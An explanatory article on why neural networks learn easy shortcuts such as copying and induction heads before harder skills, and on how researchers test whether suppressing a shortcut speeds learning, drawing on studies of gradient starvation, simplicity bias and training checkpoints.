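# When suppressing an easy shortcut speeds the learning of harder skills

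## Shortcuts, harder skills and what counts as faster learning

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes those values until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Most sets of examples allow several ways of getting the right output, some much easier to learn than others, and the network tends to learn the easy ones first. This is often harmless, but an easy mechanism can also get the training examples right without performing the intended task, and the network may then learn a harder skill late, weakly or never. Researchers have therefore tried blocking the easy mechanism during training to see whether the network learns the harder skill sooner. In language models, the easy mechanism is typically copying text that appeared earlier.

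### How a language model learns

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After "so long and thanks for", a good model gives "all" a high probability and "wasn't" almost none.

The loss measures how bad a prediction was. For a single token it is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. Each training step averages the loss over every position in a batch of text, then computes the gradient, which gives how much the average loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. The step then adjusts all the parameters a little in the direction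 that lowers the loss. A mechanism therefore grows because strengthening it lowers the loss now, regardless of how it later affects other skills.

During training, the model always receives the true preceding text, even where its own guesses were wrong. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing. It matters for copying because, when a passage repeats, the model has the correct earlier words at every position of the repeat, so one wrong guess does not affect the next.

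After training, a model can also learn a task from its prompt, which is called in-context learning. A few worked examples in the prompt often improve its answers to a new case, even though its parameters don't change.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that keep a running vector of numbers for each position in the text and update it layer by layer. An attention head is the component that moves information from one position to another. In the account that Jurafsky and Martin give in the 2025 draft of their textbook, each position produces a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The head compares the query q at position i with the key k at each position j up to and including i, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

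weight(i, j) = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), where d is the length of the key vectors.

It then sums the values using those weights and adds the result to the running vector at position i, where later layers can use it. Each layer has many heads, which can specialise in different patterns.

### Copying with an induction head

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, illustrate it with the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", which the head continues with "sat on the mat". It needs the help of another head in an earlier layer, one that writes into each position a record of the token just before it:

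| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The | cat | sat | on | the | mat | . | The | cat |
| Record of the token before | none | The | cat | sat | on | the | mat | . | The |

At position 9 the current token is "cat". The induction head's query matches the key of the position with "cat" on its record, which is position 3. The head attends to that position, reads the token there, "sat", and raises its probability as the next token. Once "sat" is at position 10, the same operation matches position 4 and raises the probability of "on". Because the query matches the records and not the tokens themselves, the head attends to the position just after the earlier "cat", which holds the answer. A single-layer model cannot do this, as Olsson and colleagues note, because the record must exist before the induction head can match on it.

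Their formal definition has two parts, and a head must meet both of them on a sequence of random tokens that repeats. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise the probability of that token (copying). Random tokens make this a clean test, since no knowledge of English helps with them. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, put a number on the first part. They take s random tokens, repeat them, and average the attention that runs from each token in the second copy to the position just after its twin in the first:

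prefix-matching score = (1 / (s − 1)) × Σ A(s + i, i + 1), for i from 1 to s − 1,

where A(s + i, i + 1) is the attention weight from position s + i to position i + 1. A head that did nothing else would score 1.

The mechanism applies the same rule to any pair of tokens, so it needs no table of which words go together, and it is useful because ordinary text repeats itself a great deal. It also appears abruptly, in a sudden change known as a phase transition. In the models that Olsson and colleagues followed through training, induction heads formed in a narrow window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Over the same stretch the models became much better at using context, which the team measured by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th.

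Based on this coincidence, Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads might carry out most in-context learning in large models. They considered their evidence strong and causal for small models with only attention layers, but correlational for large ones. They also measured in-context learning by how much the loss falls later in a text, which differs from the everyday sense of the term. A falling loss shows that context helps somehow, but much of that help could be plain repetition.

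Copying can produce the answer only on some tasks. Şahin and colleagues, following earlier work by Todd and others, separate extractive tasks, whose answer appears in the prompt, from abstractive tasks, whose answer does not. In one of their extractive examples, the prompt shows "foil car purple: foil" and then "pen cloud window". The correct answer is the first word, "pen", which the model can copy. An abstractive prompt pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then gives Egypt, and the model must recall "Cairo" from its parameters.

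Literal induction makes the correct answer less likely on the second prompt. If a colon follows each country, the last token is a colon, and the earlier colons preceded "Athens" and "Beijing", so an induction head will raise the probability of both. A model could in principle work out "Cairo" in one set of heads and still print "Beijing" because the copying heads had a larger effect on the output.

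### Shortcuts and simplicity bias

An induction head is a shortcut only relative to a task, when it lowers the training loss without doing what the designer intended. On a repeated passage, by contrast, it does what the designer would want. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. For example, a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them does well on cows in fields but fails on a cow on a beach.

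Geirhos and colleagues used a toy example to show why ordinary testing misses the problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could therefore classify the pictures equally well by shape, location or number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). Testing it on new pictures with the same layout would not show which rule it had learned. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned location.

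The usual explanation for why networks learn that rule rather than shape is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn simple predictive patterns before complex ones, or instead of them. "Simple" is hard to define, but *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines it for artificial data. A feature is simpler if a boundary made of fewer straight pieces can separate the two classes with it. The boundary needs only one piece if positive examples lie to the right of zero and negative ones to the left, but four if the classes alternate in five bands along the line.

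In their best-known experiment, Shah and colleagues tested the idea on images. They joined a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, one above the other. Every image in one class combined a 0 with a car, and every image in the other combined a 1 with a truck, so either half alone was enough to predict the label. They trained four standard image networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) on 50,000 of these combined images, and all four reached 100% accuracy.

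To find out which half the networks used, the researchers randomised one half at a time. When they swapped in digits drawn without regard to the label, the networks' scores scattered at random across the two classes. When they did the same to the photographs, the scores hardly changed, which showed that the networks relied on the digit alone. Gradient starvation is a likelier explanation for this than difficulty, since GoogLeNet reached 95.4% when it had only the photographs to learn from. In gradient starvation, the training signal for one feature shrinks because another has already made most examples correct.

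Relying on an easy feature can lower accuracy even when that feature is as reliable in testing as it was in training. In another experiment in the same paper, Shah and colleagues gave fully connected networks one simple feature that could classify only 95% of examples correctly, alongside complex features that were each perfectly predictive. The networks relied on the simple feature and reached only about 95% accuracy on test data. When the researchers removed the simple feature from the data, networks of the same sizes learned to use the complex features and reached 100%.

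How far this extends to natural data is less certain. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because features are easier to define there. The finding has held up in that setting. Longer training did not remove the bias in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024), and Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, again found that networks relied on the digit until a change to training blocked this. But randomising the halves shows only what drives a network's output, so the inner layers could retain some trace of the photograph that doesn't affect the answer.

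### Four outcomes that look alike

The comparison with and without the simple feature does not measure learning speed, because it uses only networks that have finished training. Showing that suppressing a shortcut makes a network learn a harder skill faster requires measuring that skill during training, and at least four different results can then be described as "faster".

Earlier onset means that the skill passes a stated threshold at an earlier training step. A higher level at equal training means better accuracy after the same amount of training in both runs, regardless of later accuracy. A higher final level means better accuracy once both curves have flattened. The ordinary network may also have had the skill all along, with the shortcut's output hiding it, as when "Beijing" hides "Cairo". In that case, suppression changes the test results, but the network may have learned the skill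 at the same pace without it.

An example with invented numbers shows how these can differ. Two networks start from the same parameters and train on the same text, one normally and one with copying suppressed. The table gives their accuracy, in per cent, on an abstractive task. The last column gives the normally trained network's accuracy when its copying heads are switched off only during testing.

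| Training step | Ordinary run | Suppressed run | Ordinary run, copying off at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| 4,000 | 8 | 22 | 23 |
| 8,000 | 21 | 36 | 37 |
| 12,000 | 38 | 42 | 44 |
| 20,000 | 59 | 45 | 61 |
| 40,000 | 70 | 46 | 70 |

With the threshold at 20%, the suppressed run reaches onset by step 4,000 and the ordinary run only by step 8,000. With the threshold at 50%, the suppressed run never reaches onset. It leads by 15 points at step 8,000 but trails by 14 at step 20,000, and its final level is 46%, against 70% for the ordinary run. Researchers could therefore report a clear success from these two runs if they stopped at step 8,000, or a clear failure if they stopped at step 40,000.

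The last column shows that the ordinary network also passes 20% by step 4,000 when copying is switched off at test time. Both networks had therefore acquired the skill at about the same time, and the apparent head start came from copying that spoiled the ordinary network's answers. If the ordinary network had still scored 8% at step 4,000 with copying switched off, as it did in the ordinary test, the head start would look like real learning. Some check of this kind on the ordinary run is needed to tell the two cases apart.

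"Equal training" also depends on the unit used. Equal steps means the same number of parameter updates, which amounts to equal tokens only if both runs process the same amount of text per step. Runs with equal tokens can still differ in how many of those tokens count toward the loss, because some interventions use loss masking, which leaves chosen tokens in the input but drops the prediction errors on them from the loss. In the main comparison by Şahin and colleagues, both models trained for 19,900 steps on 41.7 billion tokens, but masking removed 13.2 billion of those from one model's loss, leaving 28.5 billion. The ordinary model had reached that total at about step 13,600, so a comparison at equal counted tokens requires the masked model's last checkpoint and the ordinary model's checkpoint from about two-thirds of the way through.

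The choice of measure can considerably change the size of an effect. If the suppressed run in the table had dropped half its tokens from the loss, matching the runs by counted tokens would mean comparing its 36% at step 8,000 with the ordinary run's 8% at step 4,000, rather than with the ordinary run's 21% at step 8,000. Matching by computation gives another comparison. Masking saves little computation because masked tokens still pass through the network, while a method that adds a second component or a second pass over the text uses more computation per step, so it can run fewer steps for the same total. A developer who is short of text will care most about tokens read, and one who is short of hardware will care most about computation. Counted tokens suit the narrower question of how much a network learns from each prediction included in the loss.

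## Why an easy mechanism can slow a harder one

Once a shortcut has removed most of the error, the training signal weakens and a harder mechanism develops slowly, even if it would eventually predict better than the shortcut. We can calculate how much the signal weakens in a simple case.

### The signal that a shortcut leaves

Suppose every example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two features, a harder one and a shortcut. The harder one, called the core feature in *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024), always matches the label. The shortcut matches it on a fraction λ of examples, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The network outputs a number h and gives the correct label the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−yh)). The gradient of the loss, −log p, with respect to h has size 1 − p, which is the probability the network gives the wrong label. An example that the network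 already gets right with high confidence therefore adds almost nothing to the update.

Now suppose the network has learned the shortcut and nothing else. Its loss is lowest when it gives probability λ to whichever label the shortcut indicates, because any more confidence would cost more on the exceptions than it gained elsewhere. The remaining error is then 1 − λ where the shortcut is right and λ where it is wrong. Weighting these errors by their shares of the examples gives the average signal for the core feature:

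λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ).

With no shortcut to learn, the network starts by giving each label a probability of 1/2, so the average signal is 1/2. The ratio of the two average signals is 4λ(1 − λ). We can average the error this way because, for a given label, the core feature looks the same whether or not the shortcut agrees with the label.

| λ | Signal relative to no shortcut | Times weaker |
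|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 25 |
| 1 | 0 | no signal |

At λ = 0.99, the exceptions are one example in a hundred but supply half of the remaining signal. At λ = 1 there are no exceptions, and the signal falls towards zero as the network grows more confident. It never reaches zero, because a probability of exactly 1 would need an infinite output.

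A signal 25 times weaker doesn't necessarily make training take 25 times as long. That ratio applies only when the network has fully learned the shortcut and none of the core feature. Before then, the core feature receives more signal, and some networks make real progress on it while still learning the shortcut. Afterwards, the ratio improves because the best weight on the shortcut falls as the core feature gets stronger. Under Qiu and colleagues' formula for this later stage, the ratio for λ = 0.9 starts at 0.36, rises to about 0.55 once the core feature alone would give 88% confidence, and levels off at 0.6. For λ = 0.99, it levels off at about 0.2, which means the signal is five times weaker instead of 25.

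The slowdown also depends on the optimiser. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, so it can offset part of a uniform weakening of the gradients. Noise makes learning harder, because if half the signal comes from one example in a hundred, many batches will contain no such example.

Copying in a language model differs from this toy case because it works only where the text repeats. If copying is right 99% of the time inside a long repeated passage, the formula suggests that other mechanisms get about 4% of the usual signal from those tokens. They should still get the full signal from tokens that copying cannot predict. Applying a two-label result to a vocabulary of many thousands is a stretch, but it suggests that copying would mainly delay skills the network would otherwise have learned from repeated text.

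### Measuring the delay

Qiu and colleagues tested the argument on artificial data that let them set each feature's difficulty separately. Each example is a string of +1s and −1s. One group of positions determines the core feature, another determines the shortcut, and the rest are irrelevant.

The features come from two families of functions, parities and staircases. A parity feature is the product of all the entries in its group, so flipping any one entry flips the answer, and no smaller set of entries helps predict it. A staircase feature depends on whether x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … is at least zero. The short terms partly predict the answer, and a network can build on them to learn the longer ones. Adding entries makes both families harder to learn, but the difficulty grows exponentially for parities and only polynomially for staircases.

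The researchers trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on a steady supply of new examples. To measure onset directly, they counted the epochs (blocks of 10,000 examples) until the network's answers reached a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature. They measured this on balanced data, where the shortcut carries no information, and compared the result with training at λ = 0.5.

The core feature took longer to learn when the shortcut was simpler or more reliable. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused a substantial delay. The shortcut's reliability, λ, made little difference up to about 0.8, but above that the number of epochs needed to learn the core feature rose noticeably. For parities, learning slowed sharply above 0.9.

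The formula partly explains this threshold, since 4λ(1 − λ) is nearly flat around 0.5 and steep near 1. Qiu and colleagues suggest two other causes. At the start of training, the shortcut's gradient is proportional to λ − 1/2, so it exceeds the core feature's gradient only if the correlation is strong enough. A high λ also makes it harder for gradient descent to undo what the network has learned about the shortcut.

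With unlimited data, the shortcut only delayed learning, and even at λ = 0.99 the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. The harm lasted when data was limited, and parity networks trained on a fixed set of 40,000 examples ended up considerably worse if λ was above 0.9. The same shortcut can therefore delay a skill in one experiment and lower its final level in another.

The network mostly learned the two features in different neurons. The neurons that learned the core feature were those that had not put large weights on the shortcut's positions early in training. Neurons that had learned the shortcut mostly kept computing it. A four-layer network showed a similar division, with core neurons in one layer relying mainly on core neurons in the layer below.

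To look for this in image networks, Qiu and colleagues refitted the last layer to predict either the core feature or the shortcut, then counted the neurons that received large weights. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures where the background is correlated with the type of bird, they found 135 neurons with large weights for predicting the bird and 72 for predicting the background, with only 6 in common.

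When λ was high, the researchers could still read the shortcut from the hidden layer after the network had learned the core feature, even with long training and a penalty on large weights. When λ was about 0.6, the shortcut faded as the core feature improved. This difference arises because a correlated shortcut can lower the loss a little further as long as confidence in the core feature is finite, and it lowers the loss more when λ is high.

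### Gradient starvation

The idea predates this formula. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a case in which one feature appears in every example of a class and another appears in only a fraction q of them. Neither feature appears in the other class, so the presence of either one is enough to identify the class.

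For a network with one hidden layer, and under strong assumptions about the data, they proved a limit on how well the network learns the rarer feature. Suppose training stops when the common feature alone gives a confidence of 1 − δ. An example with only the rare feature then gets a confidence of at most

1 / (1 + ((1 − δ)/δ)^(−q)).

With q = 0.1 and a required confidence of 99.99%, the limit is 72%. The network's confidence is nearly 100% on every training example, yet it responds only moderately to a feature that should be enough to determine the answer.

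Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened all the dog pictures in a training set and darkened all the cat pictures. A standard network trained on this set scored 100% on new pictures altered in the same way but 43.2% on unaltered ones. The result shows only that the network's answers depended on brightness, though the researchers concluded that it had not learned whiskers, edges and other features of the animals.

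Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea from frequency to strength in general. In their definition, one feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens for two overlapping features in a simplified model of a very wide network. They also demonstrated it with a network of 500 hidden units that had to separate two crescents of points in a plane. When a slight shift let a straight line separate the crescents, the network used only the points' horizontal position. Longer training, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), dropout and a switch to Adam all left this unchanged.

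Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on parameters with a penalty on the network's outputs:

loss = Σ log(1 + e^(−yh)) + (κ/2) Σ h²,

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. Under weight decay a strong feature is cheap, because small parameters are enough to turn it into a large output. A penalty on outputs removes this advantage, since an output of a given size costs the same whichever feature produced it. It also gives each example a finite best output. With κ = 0.1, the loss on one example is lowest at about 84% confidence, so the network cannot keep lowering its loss by making the shortcut's contribution larger and larger. In the simplified model, the terms that tie the learning of different features together cancel out.

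The Colored MNIST task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour matched the label on 80% or 90% of the images in each training set, but on only 10% of the test images. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test, and one with spectral decoupling scored 68.4%. A network trained on grey images scored 73.0%, and label noise capped the score at 75%.

The network trained with the penalty still learned colour. Given coloured images with no digit, both networks based their predictions on the colour and scored 9.4%, but the predictions of the one with the penalty were less confident. When a digit was present, its shape could therefore outweigh the colour.

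These numbers are encouraging, but Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge an important weakness, which is that they chose the settings with access to the test conditions. In a second experiment, which involved distinguishing blond from dark-haired people in photographs, the lowest accuracy of any group rose from 40% to 83%, but this required a modified penalty with four tuned settings. Neither experiment measured how early the harder feature appeared.

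The case of λ = 1 also implies a limit to spectral decoupling. A perfect shortcut can by itself bring every output to its best value, which leaves no error for another feature to correct. Yunis likewise criticizes the method for needing data in which no single simple feature is perfectly predictive.

### How much data the harder feature needs

Gradient starvation concerns the course of training. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, ask instead which feature a network will rely on after training on N examples. They treat learning as a way of compressing the labels. A rule costs L bits to describe, and each label costs a further c bits on average to encode with the help of that rule, so the total is L + Nc. A simple rule has a small L, while an accurate rule has a small c. The harder rule gives the shorter total once N exceeds

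N* = (L_hard − L_easy) / (c_easy − c_hard).

Suppose the harder rule is always right and takes 6,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time, encoding the labels with it takes 0.47 bits per label, so the switch to the harder rule should come at about 13,000 examples. If it is right 99% of the time, encoding takes only 0.08 bits per label, and the switch moves to about 74,000 examples. A perfect shortcut needs no extra bits for the labels, so no amount of data justifies the harder rule. The gradient argument leads to the same conclusion for a perfect shortcut, but for a different reason.

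The description length of a neural network is hard to measure directly. Marty and colleagues estimate it by training networks on progressively larger datasets and adding up how much worse each earlier network predicts new labels than the final one does. A feature therefore counts as simple if a network can learn it from few examples. This makes the account less independent of the behaviour it explains than the word "bits" might suggest, but the researchers can still test it, because they measure each feature alone and then predict what happens when several compete.

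They tested it on digit images with two extra clues, a colour and a small watermark. Colour was simple but less reliable than the digit's shape. The watermark was highly predictive but required the network to memorise many patterns. As N grew, networks switched from using colour to using shape in one set of experiments, and from shape to the watermark in another. Making colour less reliable made the first switch happen earlier, and adding watermark patterns delayed the second. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

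More data is not always an advantage. In the watermark experiments, a smaller dataset kept the network relying on the digit's shape, the feature that would still work elsewhere. The observed transitions between features were more gradual than implied by the theory, which assumes that a network uses one feature at a time.

The compression account also omits training time. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained small transformers for a fixed 10,000 steps on parity problems with no shortcut present. Training on more distinct examples could lower their final accuracy. Their accuracy on the training data was also low, which indicates that they ran out of training time rather than simply overfitting. Adding steps as the data grew reduced the effect but did not remove it. Plain networks without attention improved steadily with more data.

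A larger dataset may therefore make the harder feature worth learning while also slowing a transformer's progress towards it. Transformers also have a strong bias towards simpler functions. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that they fail to learn some Boolean functions from noisy inputs, and its experiments with altered loss functions link this failure to that bias.

### Learned but unused

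One objection is that the network may learn the harder feature anyway but not use it. The main evidence for this comes from last-layer retraining. A researcher trains a network normally, freezes everything except the final layer, and refits that layer on data balanced so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The final layer can only reweight what the earlier layers already compute, so a large improvement means that those layers had already learned the harder feature. Studies by Kirichenko, Izmailov and others found that retraining only the last layer matched the best available methods on many benchmarks.

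Qiu and colleagues traced the improvement to a shift in the final-layer weights toward core neurons. In their parity networks, the average weight on core neurons was 1.58 times that on shortcut neurons before retraining and 57 times afterwards. For staircases, the ratio rose from 1.79 to 17. Retraining helped most early in training, when the hidden layer already contained some of the core feature but the output still followed the shortcut. Someone who measured only the output would therefore conclude that the network began learning the core feature later than it did.

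The objection is right about these cases, but retraining does not always recover everything. Qiu and colleagues built two harder tests, one with staircase functions and one with pairs of photographs. The table gives the correlation between the network's answers and the core feature.

| Task | Trained without the correlation | Trained with the shortcut | After last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
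| Hard staircase | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Hard photograph pairs | 0.70 | 0.375 | 0.55 |

Retraining closed about a third of the gap in the staircase task and about half in the photograph task. The rest was not available to a new final layer, which suggests that the shortcut had impaired learning in the earlier layers too. (Qiu and colleagues also used these tasks against methods that identify shortcuts from the early stages of training.)

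Much of the evidence for successful retraining also comes from networks pretrained on large image collections. Qiu and colleagues point out that such networks often represent the core feature well from the start. Retraining then recovers a feature the network learned before it was trained on data containing the shortcut, so its success is weak evidence of what the network can learn while the shortcut is present. On Waterbirds, networks that started from random parameters failed to learn the core feature at all.

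Images that join a digit to a photograph are the most demanding case, because λ is 1 for them. Shah and colleagues found the same reliance on the digit for three pairings of classes. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports accuracy of about 48% when the digits were randomised and 99.9% when the photographs were randomised.

Yunis got networks to use the photograph, but only by repeatedly blocking what earlier networks had learned. He trained a four-layer network to convergence and found the three most prominent input directions in each weight matrix. He then trained a new network that could not use those directions, added its top three to the blocked set, and repeated the process. In early rounds, swapping the car and truck photographs did not change the answers. In later rounds, it caused errors on more than 70% of examples. Muon, a newer optimiser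 that gives more weight to a network's weaker directions, did not get networks to use the photograph without the blocking.

Yunis also tested whether the middle layers held information about the photograph. A simple classifier reading those layers could tell cars from trucks 65.1% of the time in early rounds and 69.3% in later ones. The early score is above chance, so the layers held some information about the photograph even then. But even random layers pass on some information about their input, and Yunis warns that the classifier was large enough to inflate both scores. The result gives little support to the idea that the ordinary network had fully learned to recognise the vehicles but wasn't using this in its answers.

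### Signal and capacity

A shortcut can also slow the harder mechanism by occupying parts of the network that the harder mechanism needs. This competition for capacity is separate from the loss of training signal. The 4λ(1 − λ) calculation depends only on the remaining error, so it would hold however many spare neurons the network had.

In Qiu and colleagues' theory, a shortcut could compete with the core feature for a network's capacity. Under their assumptions, if a neuron's weight on each of the shortcut's positions is larger than all its weights on the core positions combined, the gradient on the core positions is zero. The neuron then cannot switch to the core feature, and a small network might not have enough other neurons to learn it. They suggest this as a consequence of the theory but did not test it by varying the size of the network.

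Extra neurons should help if the problem is a lack of capacity, but not if the shortcut has removed the signal. Changing the data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label should restore the signal at once, even if the shortcut's neurons are still in place. On the joined images, larger networks still did not use the photograph, which fits a lack of signal much better than a lack of capacity. Pezeshki and colleagues also used 500 hidden units for points in a plane, far more than the problem needed.

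An intervention can improve one of these while making the other worse. Yunis's blocking method restores the signal by making the digit harder to use, but every round removes three more directions from each weight matrix, and training becomes impossible when none are left. The method also gave no clear benefit in larger image networks, where groups of networks trained with it scored 30.4% on a new task, against 29.8% for groups that differed only in their random starting parameters. Yunis thinks the later networks probably relearned the same features in a rearranged form, which obeyed the rule against reusing directions but added nothing new.

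## Testing whether two mechanisms compete, cooperate or depend on each other

Through gradient starvation, an easy mechanism competes with the harder skill, but it may also build parts that the harder skill uses. An induction head, for example, cannot work without an earlier head that records the previous token. Blocking the easy mechanism may help the harder skill if the two compete, but will harm it if the harder skill depends on the easy mechanism, so researchers need to know how the two are related before they intervene. The table shows what to expect for the harder skill under each relation.

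| Easy mechanism is a | If researchers strengthen it | If researchers suppress it |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor | Harder skill comes later or is weaker | Harder skill comes sooner or is stronger |
| Helper | Harder skill comes sooner | Harder skill comes later |
| Prerequisite | Harder skill comes sooner, if it was waiting for the easy one | Harder skill does not appear |
| Bystander | No change | No change |

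A pair of mechanisms can fit more than one row. They may share some parts of the network while competing for others, and how much they help or harm each other can change during training.

There are four main kinds of test. From weakest to strongest, researchers can compare when the two mechanisms appear, switch off the easy one at successive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), strengthen it during training, or suppress it during training. The first two don't change training, so they can't show how the harder skill would have developed without the easy mechanism.

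### Timing

If the harder skill appears before the easy mechanism, it cannot have needed that mechanism. The opposite order is much less informative. The harder skill may come second because it needs the easy mechanism, because the easy mechanism held it back, or because it is harder. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, found that a model's loss falls rapidly while its ability to copy from context lags. Copying ability then abruptly reaches its ceiling. Whatever the model learned first could have helped copying or delayed it.

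Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found a more suggestive pattern when they compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry the task itself. In a prompt that pairs countries with capitals, a function vector head would pass on something like "give the capital" rather than a particular city. To find these heads, the researchers averaged a head's output over many prompts for one task and inserted the average into prompts with shuffled example answers. The head's score is

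FV score = P(correct answer, with the average inserted) − P(correct answer, without it).

Yin and Steinhardt followed induction heads and function vector heads through eight checkpoints of seven models from Pythia, a family of open language models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended with high function vector scores had earlier scored as high on induction as the specialised induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function vector scores rose, and no head made the opposite change. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism.

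This evidence is correlational because it comes only from observing ordinary training runs. A head might learn copying and then the harder function because it is in a useful place in the network, even if the first doesn't help it learn the second. It might even have learned the harder function sooner if it had not learned copying first. Some function vector heads never had high induction scores, so not every head has to go through an induction stage, though these heads could still have relied on induction heads elsewhere.

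Yin and Steinhardt also consider that the heads may do both jobs at once, and that their induction scores may fall because their attention spreads over more uses. They suggest testing the stepping-stone idea by removing induction heads during training.

A disturbance that affects both mechanisms does not separate them either. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), adding layers to a model early in training disrupted its induction and function vector scores, and both then recovered. The regular checkpoints in those runs were also too far apart to show when induction heads first formed.

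### Ablation at successive checkpoints

Ablation means switching off a component of a trained model, often by replacing its output with an average, and measuring the change in performance. Repeating this at several checkpoints shows when the component helps performance and when it harms it. Ablation can also reveal a skill that the easy mechanism was masking.

Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads from 12 models while sparing the strongest function vector heads, then tested the models on new cases after ten worked examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, this did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the strongest induction heads did much more damage. So the trained models hardly needed pure induction heads for these tasks, but they may have needed them at step 5,000 of training to develop the function vector heads.

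According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, an explanation that holds at one checkpoint may not hold at another. A component can also remain after it stops being useful. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of neurons that respond to a single class. These neurons seemed a promising way to understand networks until later studies found that they lower performance and are left over from early training.

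Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, applied ablation both early and late in training. In their task, a sentence names Mary and John, then breaks off after "John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with Mary. They scored whether a model preferred the correct name to the repeated one, so guessing gives 50%. Pythia models started near 50%, fell well below it, then rose to nearly 100%. At step 2,000, the model with 160 million parameters was right on only 31.7% of prompts, though its general loss was falling throughout this period. They found the same dip in all nine other training runs they checked at this size.

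To find the cause, the researchers selected heads whose removal helped on one set of prompts and tested them on another. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name strengthened the models' preference for the correct name at all three main model sizes. When they changed the name that the heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution shifted to the new name, so the heads were copying names.

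The finished models also had a head that lowered the score of the repeated name. In the 160-million-parameter model, the share of this head's attention on the second "John" rose from less than 1% at step 2,000 to 85% at step 3,000. Putting the head's final parameters into the early model raised the early model's accuracy from 31.7% to 68.7%. Across the three model sizes, the transplant closed 35% to 68% of the gap between the early and final preferences.

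These results show that copying spoiled the early answers, but not that it delayed the suppressing head. The suppressing head might even need copying to develop first, since a head that lowers the repeated name has little to correct until something else raises it. Dahiya and Blondin mention this possibility and the alternative that the training data determines the order. They note that deciding between the two explanations would require changing how copying develops during training and measuring the effect on suppression.

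Their results also show that a single checkpoint can be misleading. Replacing the model's internal state at the second "John" raised the score difference between the correct and repeated names by 0.95 at step 2,000 but lowered it by 4.12 at the end of training. Anyone who saw only the early result might block information that the finished model needs. Similar reversals occurred in larger Pythia models and in two other model families, though the researchers traced the copying and suppressing heads in detail only in the three Pythia models.

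### Strengthening the easy mechanism

If strengthening the easy mechanism during training delays the harder skill, the two probably compete. If the harder skill develops sooner, the easy mechanism probably helps it. If the timing doesn't change, the result is hard to interpret, because the harder skill may depend on the easy mechanism even if making that mechanism stronger adds nothing.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added snippets designed to exercise induction heads, each consisting of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20. The chance of inserting a snippet before each natural text started at 50% and fell steadily to zero over the run. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters with and without snippets, using the same computation in each comparison.

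The effect on induction heads depended on model size. In the two smaller models, the snippets made induction heads appear two or three layers earlier and slightly increased their number. At 1 billion parameters, induction activity peaked higher and in earlier layers in the ordinary model. Among the top heads in each layer, 12 showed some copying in the ordinary model and 6 in the model trained on repeated snippets. The paper's conclusion that the snippets reliably increase induction activity is therefore too strong for the largest model. Sabry and Belz examined only finished models, so their results don't show when in training the heads formed.

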